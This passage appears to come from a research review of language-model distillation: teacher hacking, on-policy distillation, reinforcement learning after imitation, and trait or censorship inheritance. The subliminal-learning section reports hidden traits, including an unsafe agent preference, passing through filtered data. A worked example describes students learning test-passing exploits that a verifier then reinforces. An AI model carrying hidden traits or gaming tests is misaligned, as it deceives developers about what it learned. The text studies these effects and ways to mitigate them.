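Some recent results also suggest that unfiltered data can be better. In *Stepwise-Querying* (2026), students trained on all the teacher's reasoning did better than those trained only on traces with correct answers. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) used two language models to grade 10,000 wrong attempts from each of its datasets and concluded that most intermediate steps were correct. The more accurate grader made 3 errors in 200 labels.

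A right answer is still better training data than a wrong answer to the same question. According to *Stepwise-Querying*, Lippmann and Yang found in 2025 that wrong-answer traces improved students, but right-answer traces improved them more. It is therefore worth replacing a wrong answer when the teacher can supply a right one, but it may not be worth deleting the question. For agents, a developer can keep a failed trajectory and mask its harmful steps. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026), this raised a student's score on SWE-bench Verified from 30.9% to 32.2%.

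### Habits that an answer check misses

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined open models trained on the output of systems such as ChatGPT. Imitation improved the students' style, persona and ability to follow instructions, but improved their factual accuracy, coding and problem solving much less. Raters had trouble telling the students' answers from the teacher's.

The older result's conclusion about problem solving no longer holds in general. Training on 4,618 correct traces raised the AIME 2024 score of Li, Cao and colleagues' student from 16.7% to 40.0%. The older result still shows how a student can copy its teacher's style without gaining its knowledge.

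A habit copied from the teacher can cause errors in the student. In *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026), the teacher saw the correct diagnosis before it wrote an explanation, and some explanations referred to this known answer. These examples all had correct answers, so an answer check would not have removed them. The student learned the phrasing and sometimes referred to a known diagnosis during testing, when it had not been given one. When the diagnosis it named was wrong, the student repeated it as its final answer 74.5% of the time.

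The first student's accuracy was 20.5% when it did not use the phrasing and 2.7% when it used the phrasing with a wrong diagnosis. Part of that drop reflects harder cases, since a second student, trained without the phrases, scored only about 11% on the cases where the first had named a wrong diagnosis. Removing the phrases with a simple filter raised accuracy over all cases by 2.4 points, but someone had to discover the habit before writing the filter.

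### Imitating the teacher too well

In theory, a student can also get worse as it imitates its teacher more closely. Suppose the right probability for some word is 0.5, the teacher gives it 0.7 and the untrained student gives it 0.2. Training the student to match the teacher improves its estimate until it reaches 0.5, then makes it worse as it continues toward 0.7.

Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, call this teacher hacking. If $p_s^{(k)}$ is the student after $k$ steps of training, $p_t$ the teacher and $\rho$ the true distribution, teacher hacking means that

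$$\text{dist}(p_s^{(k)}, p_t)\ \text{falls while}\ \text{dist}(p_s^{(k)}, \rho)\ \text{rises}$$

The true distribution of good answers is unknown, so the researchers used a third model as a substitute. This "oracle", with 3 billion parameters, generated responses to real prompts, and the teacher and student both first trained on a small set of those responses. The student then learned only from the teacher's probabilities. In the main experiment, a teacher with 800 million parameters taught a student with 250 million to summarize news articles over 50 passes through 200,000 prompts.

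When the teacher's responses stayed the same on every pass, the student kept getting closer to the teacher but after a while moved away from the oracle, with both distances measured on new prompts. In ordinary overfitting, the student would also have stopped getting closer to the teacher on those prompts.

Fresh responses from either the teacher or the student prevented the problem. In the single-word example, the same reversal would occur with any source of responses, so repeated training on the same text must have caused most of the problem here. The predicted reversal did appear in Apple's pretraining study, among the large students that temporarily beat their teachers.

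The experiments suggest several remedies:

- **Fewer passes.** With one to three passes through a fixed dataset, the distance from the oracle did not rise.
- **More prompts.** With the number of responses fixed, using half or a fifth as many prompts and several responses to each made the effect stronger.
- **More responses.** When the prompts were fixed, two or three responses to each one helped.

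Tiapkin and colleagues also found a warning sign of teacher hacking that requires no oracle. With fresh responses, the student's distance from the teacher fell along a straight line on a log-log plot against training time. With fixed responses, the distance deviated from that line at about the point where teacher hacking began.

These limits may not apply directly to reasoning traces, because the models were small and of an older design, the tasks were summarizing, translating and following instructions, and the measure was distance between probabilities instead of accuracy. For example, Guha and colleagues' student models did well with 16 answers per question, so using fewer questions need not hurt benchmark scores.

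A teacher's probabilities can also favor errors from the start. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) compared the probabilities that teachers gave to right and wrong solutions of the same problem. On some tasks, teachers gave the wrong solution the higher probability over half the time, and doubling the teacher's size lowered that rate by only a few percentage points. This matters most for on-policy distillation, where such probabilities can steer the student toward wrong reasoning.

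### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A student can pick up a teacher's trait even when the training data shows no visible error or habit. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 as subliminal learning. In their basic experiment, a teacher instructed to love cats continues lists of random numbers, and a filter removes every response that contains anything besides numbers. A student fine-tuned on the remaining responses becomes more likely to name the cat as its favorite animal.

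Cloud and colleagues found the same effect with code and with reasoning traces, but not when teacher and student came from different base models. A shared base model matters because the numbers have no ordinary meaning that could carry the trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains the effect through steering vectors, which are fixed shifts in a model's internal activity. The teacher's preference for cats shifts its activity in one direction, which slightly changes the numbers it generates. A student with the same internal structure can learn to reproduce those numbers by learning the same shift, which also gives it the preference for cats. Training a different model on the same numbers would not produce that shift.

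Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a cheap method of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters $W_0$ alone and learns a small addition to them:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ sets how much the addition can express, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the preference for cats passed most strongly at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect weakened at much lower or higher ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all of the student's parameters.

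The student's system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of a conversation, also had to be the same in training and testing. The table shows how often students at rank 8 mentioned wolves when asked about animals, after training on numbers from a teacher with a strong preference for wolves. Without this training, the model mentioned wolves 8.9% of the time.

| Prompt in training | Tested as "Qwen" | Tested with no prompt | Tested as "ChatGPT" |
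|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 20.8% | 12.9% | 18.8% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |
| None | 1.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |

The matching prompt gives the highest number in every column. The preference is very strong with the ChatGPT prompt, but it mostly disappears with a different prompt. When Nief and colleagues switched off the LoRA addition only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, the students trained with that prompt lost most of their preference.

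Calling the effect an artifact may still be too strong in some cases. Cloud and colleagues got their most reliable results with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not say how that service trains models. Developers also use LoRA widely, so an effect that depends on it can occur in practice.

Other studies disagree about how well using a different base model or filtering the data prevents transfer. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that traits transfer most consistently when teacher and student share a base model, but cites an experiment in which traits passed between different models when the questions covered a broad range of subjects. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that traits can transfer through faithfully paraphrased text, and even through text whose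 content contradicts the trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), the strength of transfer varied widely across 30 traits, but training on one trait tended to transfer related ones too.

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) is the study closest to agent training. Its teachers had an unsafe preference, and its students trained only on safe trajectories from which a keyword filter had removed any mention of that preference. The students still picked it up. In one setting, the teacher preferred `chmod`, which changes who may read or run a file, to other permission commands. In two other settings, the agent only had to choose a plan in a single turn, which differs from a long terminal task.

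The risk of a student picking up unwanted traits from its teacher seems low for most small reasoning models, because their teachers come from other base models and the clearest evidence of transfer is for simple preferences. The risk is higher when a model trains on its own output, or when teacher and student started from the same base model, as AM-Thinking-v1 and its student did.

### A censored teacher and a finance dataset

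Chinese open models are popular teachers, and many of them avoid or soften certain political subjects. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, tested whether such censorship passes to a student that learns something else. They work for CTGT, which sells AI models and uses the article to promote its finance models, so it had an interest in the answer. It has released the questions, the evaluation code and models.

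CTGT trained a student, the American model GPT-OSS-120B, on text that its teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, wrote for financial reasoning problems. It then asked each model 152 pairs of questions. One question in each pair concerned a sensitive subject in China, and the other concerned a similar event elsewhere. For example, one pair covered the Great Leap Forward famine and the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four language models from American companies scored each answer for censorship from 0 to 100. The table covers the 76 political pairs.

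| Model | Questions on China | Matched questions | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 71.2 | 25.8 | +45.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, no further training | 15.8 | 15.3 | +0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trained on its own corrected text | 15.5 | 15.2 | +0.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trained on DeepSeek's text | 14.1 | 15.5 | −1.4 |

The teacher's gap is large, but its student's gap doesn't differ significantly from the untouched model's. With the 76 pairs on politically awkward economic events included, the teacher's gap was 32.0 points, and the three GPT-OSS models had gaps between 2.6 and 3.9 points. The matched questions make this a better test than counting refusals, because they distinguish a model that avoids China's difficult subjects from one that avoids difficult subjects in general.

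The result is credible but narrow. Subliminal learning is least likely when the teacher and student have different base models, as they did here. Financial reasoning problems would also rarely lead the teacher to refuse or soften an answer, so the student probably saw few examples of censorship to copy. Training on DeepSeek's answers to questions about history or politics could easily turn out differently. The experiment supports using a censored teacher for a narrow technical subject but provides little evidence about using one for general conversation.

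CTGT also found that the student did equally well on financial reasoning when it trained on text it had written itself after getting hints about its mistakes. Where this works, a developer doesn't have to ask whether the student inherited errors or traits from another company's model.

### Errors over several generations

Students often become teachers. If each generation trains on the previous one's output, old errors can persist while new ones join them. Suppose the first teacher is wrong on 20% of problems, every student copies its teacher's wrong answers, and each student also gets 5% of the remaining problems wrong. With $e_n$ as the error rate of generation $n$,

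$$e_{n+1} = e_n + 0.05\,(1-e_n)$$

The table compares this with two ways to limit the growth. In one, every generation trains on correct solutions that people have written for some of the problems. In the other, the verifier from the earlier example filters each dataset.

| Training data for each generation | First student | Fifth student |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's answers, unfiltered | 24% wrong | 38% wrong |
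| Human solutions to 20% of problems | 20% wrong | 21% wrong |
| Human solutions to 50% of problems | 15% wrong | 10% wrong |
| Teacher's answers, filtered | 6% wrong | 5% wrong |

Retaining human data corrects a fixed share of the errors in each generation, so the error rate levels off when corrections equal new errors. The verifier does better in this example, but the calculation favors it by assuming that students can solve the problems it removed as well as those it kept. The unfiltered row probably overstates the errors, since real students don't copy every one. Misra and colleagues' results also suggest that reinforcement learning with correct answers could undo much of the accumulated damage.

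Filtering with a verifier can make the errors it misses more common. Suppose 40% of a teacher's programs are right and pass the tests, 2% are wrong but pass by exploiting a gap in the tests, and the rest fail. The exploit then makes up 4.8% of the filtered dataset, more than double its original share. A student that learns the exploit will produce it more often, and the same tests will accept it again. Changing the tests between generations, or having people inspect a sample of the accepted programs, would interrupt this cycle.

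Variety can disappear as well, a problem researchers call model collapse. If a teacher uses a certain method in 1% of its solutions and supplies 100 solutions on the subject, there is a 37% chance that none of them uses it. The student then has no example to learn from, and its own students probably won't either. The original human solutions can bring the method back if each new generation still trains on them, but a verifier can't, because it only removes text.

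## Training methods that let a student pass its teacher

A student that trains only on one teacher's unfiltered output can at best copy that teacher. To do better, it needs information that output doesn't contain. In the last example, some of this information came from the human solutions and the verifier. It can also come from software tests, rewards from an environment and the student's own attempts.

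### What lifts the ceiling

An answer key changes what the student imitates. Suppose the teacher writes response $y$ to question $x$ with probability $p_T(y \mid x)$, and $r(x,y)$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. After rejection sampling, the remaining responses follow

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{p_T(y \mid x)\,r(x,y)}{\sum_{y'} p_T(y' \mid x)\,r(x,y')}$$

A student that perfectly imitates the filtered data matches $q$, the distribution of that data, rather than the teacher. If the teacher solves a question 60% of the time, this student solves it every time. It benefits on new questions only if it has learned something general. For programs, tests can serve as the filter. They can also provide information that neither model has, such as whether the code finishes within a time limit.

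Reinforcement learning can leave the teacher out altogether, because it maximizes the average reward of the student's own attempts:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

This formula has no term for the teacher, so nothing in it pulls the student back toward the teacher's score. The reward can come from an answer key, tests, or an environment such as a terminal, where a command either works or fails.

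The student can use knowledge from its pretraining to write solutions that the teacher never would. Without a check, though, the student's attempts don't show which solutions are right. In October 2025, for example, the AI company Thinking Machines reported in *On-Policy Distillation* that training Qwen3-32B on its own responses made it worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate.

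These methods are also limited because the verifier can be wrong, the student has to succeed sometimes, and a model that writes the problems can restrict what they cover.

### On-policy distillation, step by step

If a student trained on its teacher's text makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it has to continue from a kind of text it never saw in training. On-policy distillation trains the student on its own text instead:

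1. The student writes a response to a question.
2. The teacher reads the response once and calculates the probability it would have given to each token.
3. The training program scores each token by comparing the two models' probabilities.
4. An update makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

The score for token $y_t$ is

$$A_t = \log p_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

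Suppose the student has reached 33 in the pencil problem and then starts to subtract another 12. If it gave the first token of that step a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the score is −3.7. A token to which the student gave 0.3 and the teacher gives 0.9 has a score of +1.1. Averaged over the student's choices, the score is the negative of the reverse KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_T) = \mathbb{E}_{y_t \sim p_\theta}\big[\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

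SFT on the teacher's text minimizes forward KL divergence, which penalizes the student for giving low probability to text the teacher writes. Reverse KL penalizes the student for writing text the teacher wouldn't. The student can't get a score for a token it never writes, so developers usually begin with some SFT.

The reverse KL divergence is zero when the student and teacher agree, whether or not they are right. On-policy distillation therefore still limits the student to the teacher's level, even though the student writes the text. In one of Thinking Machines' examples, a student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as arithmetic and didn't account for melting. The teacher's scores penalized the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, because it was predictable from the preceding text.

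### Cost and accuracy

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team trained its six smaller Qwen3 models in two stages. Each model first learned from its teachers' responses, then from the probabilities a teacher assigned to the model's own responses, which is called on-policy distillation. The team also compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning, including on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

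| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's responses only | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation produced a better student than reinforcement learning in a tenth of the GPU-hours, assuming that a suitable teacher already exists. That student still scored lower than both teacher models, Qwen3-32B (81.4%) and Qwen3-235B-A22B (85.7%). Reinforcement learning is not limited by a teacher's ability, but in this comparison the student it trained also scored lower than both teachers.

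Thinking Machines repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base. SFT on 400,000 of QwQ-32B's responses brought the student to 60% on AIME 2024, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised it to 70%. The researchers estimate that SFT alone would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach 70%. They calculate that on-policy distillation used 9 times less compute than SFT if the teacher's responses already exist, and about 30 times less if someone has to generate them. These ratios assume the SFT trend holds for five times as much data, which the researchers did not test.

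The teacher in this run was Qwen3-8B, which is the same size as the student and built from the same base model. Thinking Machines chose it because it worked slightly better than Qwen3-32B, although they calculated the compute figures for the larger teacher.

A second experiment shows where the compute savings come from. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched the teacher's score in fewer than 10 steps but did not surpass it. Reinforcement learning gives one score for a whole response, while the teacher scores every token. Most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into finding a good strategy, and copying that strategy afterward takes little.

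The strongest model isn't necessarily the best teacher in on-policy distillation either. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the strongest of several teachers was the least effective for a 1.7-billion-parameter student, whose score on AIME 2025 stayed near 2%. *Train4Merge* (2026) compared teachers with similar scores, some trained by SFT and others by reinforcement learning. Students of the reinforcement-learning teachers scored 4.3 points higher on agent tasks, but less than a point higher on reasoning and perception. These teachers had stayed closer to the model that they and their students started from, which may have made them easier to copy.

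### Loosening the tie to the teacher

A teacher's probabilities can favor wrong solutions and penalize correct ones that take a different route. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a verifier's result to decide when to trust them. With responses of up to 1,000 tokens, this method beat ordinary on-policy distillation by 2.9 points. *Verify Before You Distill* (2026) also checks the teacher's own attempts at each question, and where the teacher is unreliable, the student learns from the verifier alone.

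A teacher's guidance can be correct and still not help the student, because the student must finish the solution itself and may be unable to carry out the teacher's method. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves that moving the student closer to the teacher at one token does not necessarily raise the student's chance of success.

*Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) loosens the tie without a verifier. It compares the teacher with a reference model, such as the teacher before its reinforcement learning, and trains the student to go further in the same direction. The student's target becomes

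$$p^*(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_T(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the target is the teacher itself. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the reference gives the first a probability of 0.5 while the teacher gives it 0.7. With $\lambda = 2$, the target gives it about 0.84. If training improved the teacher, more of the same change may improve the student further, but it would also exaggerate any mistake the teacher picked up. When the researchers used this method to combine several specialists, all trained from one model, into a single student, the student passed the specialists.

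### Checking tool calls before they run

On-policy distillation has another problem when the student uses tools. By the time the teacher scores a bad search query, the search has already run and the student has continued from its results. *Persistent Teacher Anchoring for Tool-Using Agents* (Park, Song and colleagues, 2026) moves the teacher's check to before the tool call runs.

The student proposes a short piece of text. The teacher accepts each token that is among its own most likely choices. It replaces the first token that isn't with its top choice and discards the rest of the piece, and the student continues from there. A tool call runs only after the teacher has checked the whole turn. The student then trains to match the teacher's probabilities on the accepted text, but not on the tool's output.

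Park and colleagues tested this as preparation for reinforcement learning. A 1.7-billion-parameter student searched for facts in one setting, and a 2-billion-parameter student zoomed in on parts of images in the other. Both teachers had 32 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy averaged over the benchmarks in each setting, both for a single attempt and for at least one success in four attempts.

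| Training | Search, one attempt | Search, one of four | Images, one attempt | Images, one of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 30.8% | 58.7% | 67.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 23.5% | 32.7% | 61.9% | 68.1% |
| On-policy distillation first | 23.3% | 32.1% | 58.3% | 67.2% |
| Teacher anchoring first | 24.5% | 34.6% | 63.6% | 70.0% |

Teacher anchoring had the highest score on all four averages, one to two points above reinforcement learning alone. Park and colleagues trained each version only once, so leads of this size are uncertain. Ordinary on-policy distillation was slightly worse than no distillation on three averages and clearly worse on the fourth.

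Corrections inside tool calls were rare but seem to have been important. In the image setting, they made up 0.82% of the accepted tokens. When the researchers left the student's original calls uncorrected, its accuracy on one benchmark before reinforcement learning fell from 61.1% to 50.0%, below the 57.9% from ordinary on-policy distillation. Anchoring still depends on the teacher's judgment, so it doesn't by itself let the student pass its teacher, but the later reinforcement learning can because it rewards correct answers.

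### Reinforcement learning after imitation

Raoof and colleagues show how much reinforcement learning can improve an agent, and how much the result depends on earlier training. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter student on GLM-4.7's trajectories, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for passing tests on pymethods2test, the best of their eight task sources for this stage. They also tried reinforcement learning on the model without first training it on the trajectories.

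| Training | SWE-bench Verified-100 | TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 1.0% | 7.8% | 1.9% |
| Imitation only | 23.7% | 14.8% | 6.7% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 16.0% | 13.5% |

The imitating student gained 12 points on SWE-bench, while the untrained model gained less than one point on average and got worse on SWE-bench. A model that can hardly use the terminal rarely earns a reward to learn from. Raoof and colleagues report that the imitating student replaced loops of thinking and searching with a shorter routine of exploring, editing and submitting.

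The size of the gain depended heavily on the source of the tasks. With five of the other seven sources, the student's average score on the three benchmarks changed by no more than about a point. The gain from the best source is also somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose that source by its scores on these same benchmarks.

Training on more trajectories worked about as well on average as adding reinforcement learning. A student trained only by imitation, on 100,000 trajectories, averaged 27.4% over seven benchmarks, compared with 27.9% for a student trained on 10,000 trajectories and then by reinforcement learning on 5,000 tasks. The imitation-only student scored higher on the full SWE-bench Verified set (38.9% against 31.9%) but lower on Terminal-Bench (10.9% against 13.5%).

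Qwen's largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, passed its teacher. Its first reasoning examples came from QwQ-32B, which scores 79.5% on AIME 2024. The student scored 70.1% after the imitation stage, and 170 steps of reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems raised its score to 85.1%. But this student was seven times larger than its teacher. Students are usually smaller than their teachers, so a closer match is the 30-billion-parameter student that overtook GPT-OSS-120B on one mathematics benchmark after imitation and reinforcement learning with a code interpreter.

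### Does the better teacher's advantage last?

The direct test would train copies of one student on text from different teachers, then give every copy the same reinforcement learning. No published experiment seems to do this, so the evidence comes from studies that vary something other than the teacher.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) varied the quality of one teacher's responses. Qwen2.5-32B wrote eight answers to each of 4,500 medical prompts, and the researchers trained students on either the four best or the four worst. The better answers gave a small early advantage, but after 300 steps of reinforcement learning the two groups scored similarly. Misra and colleagues' damaged solutions also made no lasting difference. In OpenAI's comparison of exact reasoning with summaries, however, the students given exact reasoning were still ahead after a small amount of reinforcement learning.

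In *RL Starts before RL*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) kept the teacher fixed and varied how students learned from it. The students had 8 billion parameters and the teachers had 32 billion. Students in the same column pair received the same reinforcement learning.

| Preparation | Text, before | Text, after | Images, before | Images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5 | 51.9 | 58.8 | 61.7 |
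| SFT on the teacher's correct responses | 37.8 | 47.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| On-policy distillation | 37.0 | 59.2 | 60.7 | 63.0 |

In the text tests, the three students scored within about a point of each other before reinforcement learning and nearly 12 points apart afterward, so the earlier score is a poor guide to the later one. Coverage was no better, since it was about 80% with 64 attempts both after on-policy distillation and with no preparation. Dong and colleagues suggest that on-policy distillation moves the student toward the teacher's better choices while leaving alternatives open. SFT made the student much more certain at the words where reasoning can branch, which left fewer alternatives for reinforcement learning to build on.

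Here the student did worse with SFT than with no preparation, the reverse of the result for terminal agents, probably because it could already do the tasks. A little imitation can still help such a student. In *SPEAR* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter student did best with about 30% of the training problems used for SFT and the rest for reinforcement learning. Its final score gradually fell as the SFT share rose above that level.

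Distilling from the teacher after reinforcement learning can undo the gain. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a student that reached 38.5% through reinforcement learning, within 3.6 points of its teacher. On-policy distillation from that teacher then lowered its score to 28.4%. By contrast, a short round of SFT before distillation raised the result from 33.6% to 35.4%.

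### New abilities or better odds?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model's coverage (the share of problems solved at least once) was about 9% higher than its trained version's at 128 attempts.

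Suppose a base model solves one problem 2% of the time and another 1% of the time. If it attempts each problem 128 times, its expected coverage (the share of problems it solves at least once) is 82%. If reinforcement learning then raises the first success rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, average accuracy rises from 1.5% to 45%, but coverage falls to 50%.

By contrast, Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces had higher coverage than its base model at every number of attempts. They concluded that distillation can introduce new reasoning patterns, while current reinforcement learning can't. In the Qwen team's comparison, coverage at 64 attempts likewise rose with on-policy distillation but not with reinforcement learning.

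Yue and colleagues' evidence about distillation comes from a single student trained on about 800,000 examples. Its teacher, DeepSeek-R1, learned much of its reasoning through reinforcement learning, so the patterns that were new to the student may have come from reinforcement learning on a larger model.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) disputes the claim that reinforcement learning cannot create new abilities. It argues that reinforcement learning can do so by improving the small steps of a long solution. If a model gets each of ten steps right 30% of the time, it completes all ten about once in 170,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises each step to 90%, it completes all ten 35% of the time. Before that training, the full solution was out of reach for any realistic number of attempts, though someone could still call the improvement sharpening because every step was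 already possible. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a related case for training in stages, since the problems that give ordinary reinforcement learning no signal are the ones that most need new methods.

The dispute was still open in October 2026. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reviews evidence that the effect of reinforcement learning is concentrated at a few decision points in a response. Putting the trained model's tokens into the base model's response at those points recovers most of the improvement. For some models, starting the response with a word such as "Alright" recovers much of it. These results support the sharpening account of many current training runs, but they don't show that longer or better-designed runs face the same limit.

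A student can pass its teacher's benchmark score either way. If training makes it reliably solve many problems that it used to solve only occasionally, its average score can pass the teacher's without any new ability. The dispute matters more for problems that the student never solves.

### A student that sees the answer

For those problems, a human expert can supply what both the student and any available teacher lack. But fine-tuning directly on expert solutions tends to make reasoning models worse, because experts skip steps that a reader can fill in. In *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026) use the student to fill in those steps.

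In one method, the teacher is a frozen copy of the student with an expert's solution in its prompt. For reasoning models, the student generates each token without seeing the solution, and the teacher replaces any token it gives too low a probability. This produces a detailed trace that follows the expert's argument, mostly in the student's style. Because the teacher's score on such problems now depends on an expert's help, it does not limit the score the student can reach.

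Access to the answer also creates a risk, as the rare-disease study found. The teacher may jump to a known result without justifying it. Mendes and colleagues therefore add a second frozen copy, which sees only the key intermediate results, and train the student to move away from it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \Big[\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{full}}) - \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{partial}})\Big]$$

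Here $p_{\text{full}}$ comes from the copy with the whole solution, $p_{\text{partial}}$ from the copy with only the results, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the second term.

Mendes and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 417 contest problems that it had failed to solve in 32 attempts. Its coverage rose on three harder mathematics benchmarks, while reinforcement learning on the same problems lowered it. They trained Qwen3 models on 669 olympiad proofs, which have no final answer for a verifier to check. They report coverage gains of up to 31% with 128 attempts. The Qwen3 students also matched their earlier results with about half as many tokens.

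Accuracy on a single attempt matters more to most users, and on the hardest of these benchmarks it is only around 5%. The expert's reasoning was essential. The model got worse when the researchers gave it only the final answer as a hint and trained it on its own explanations.
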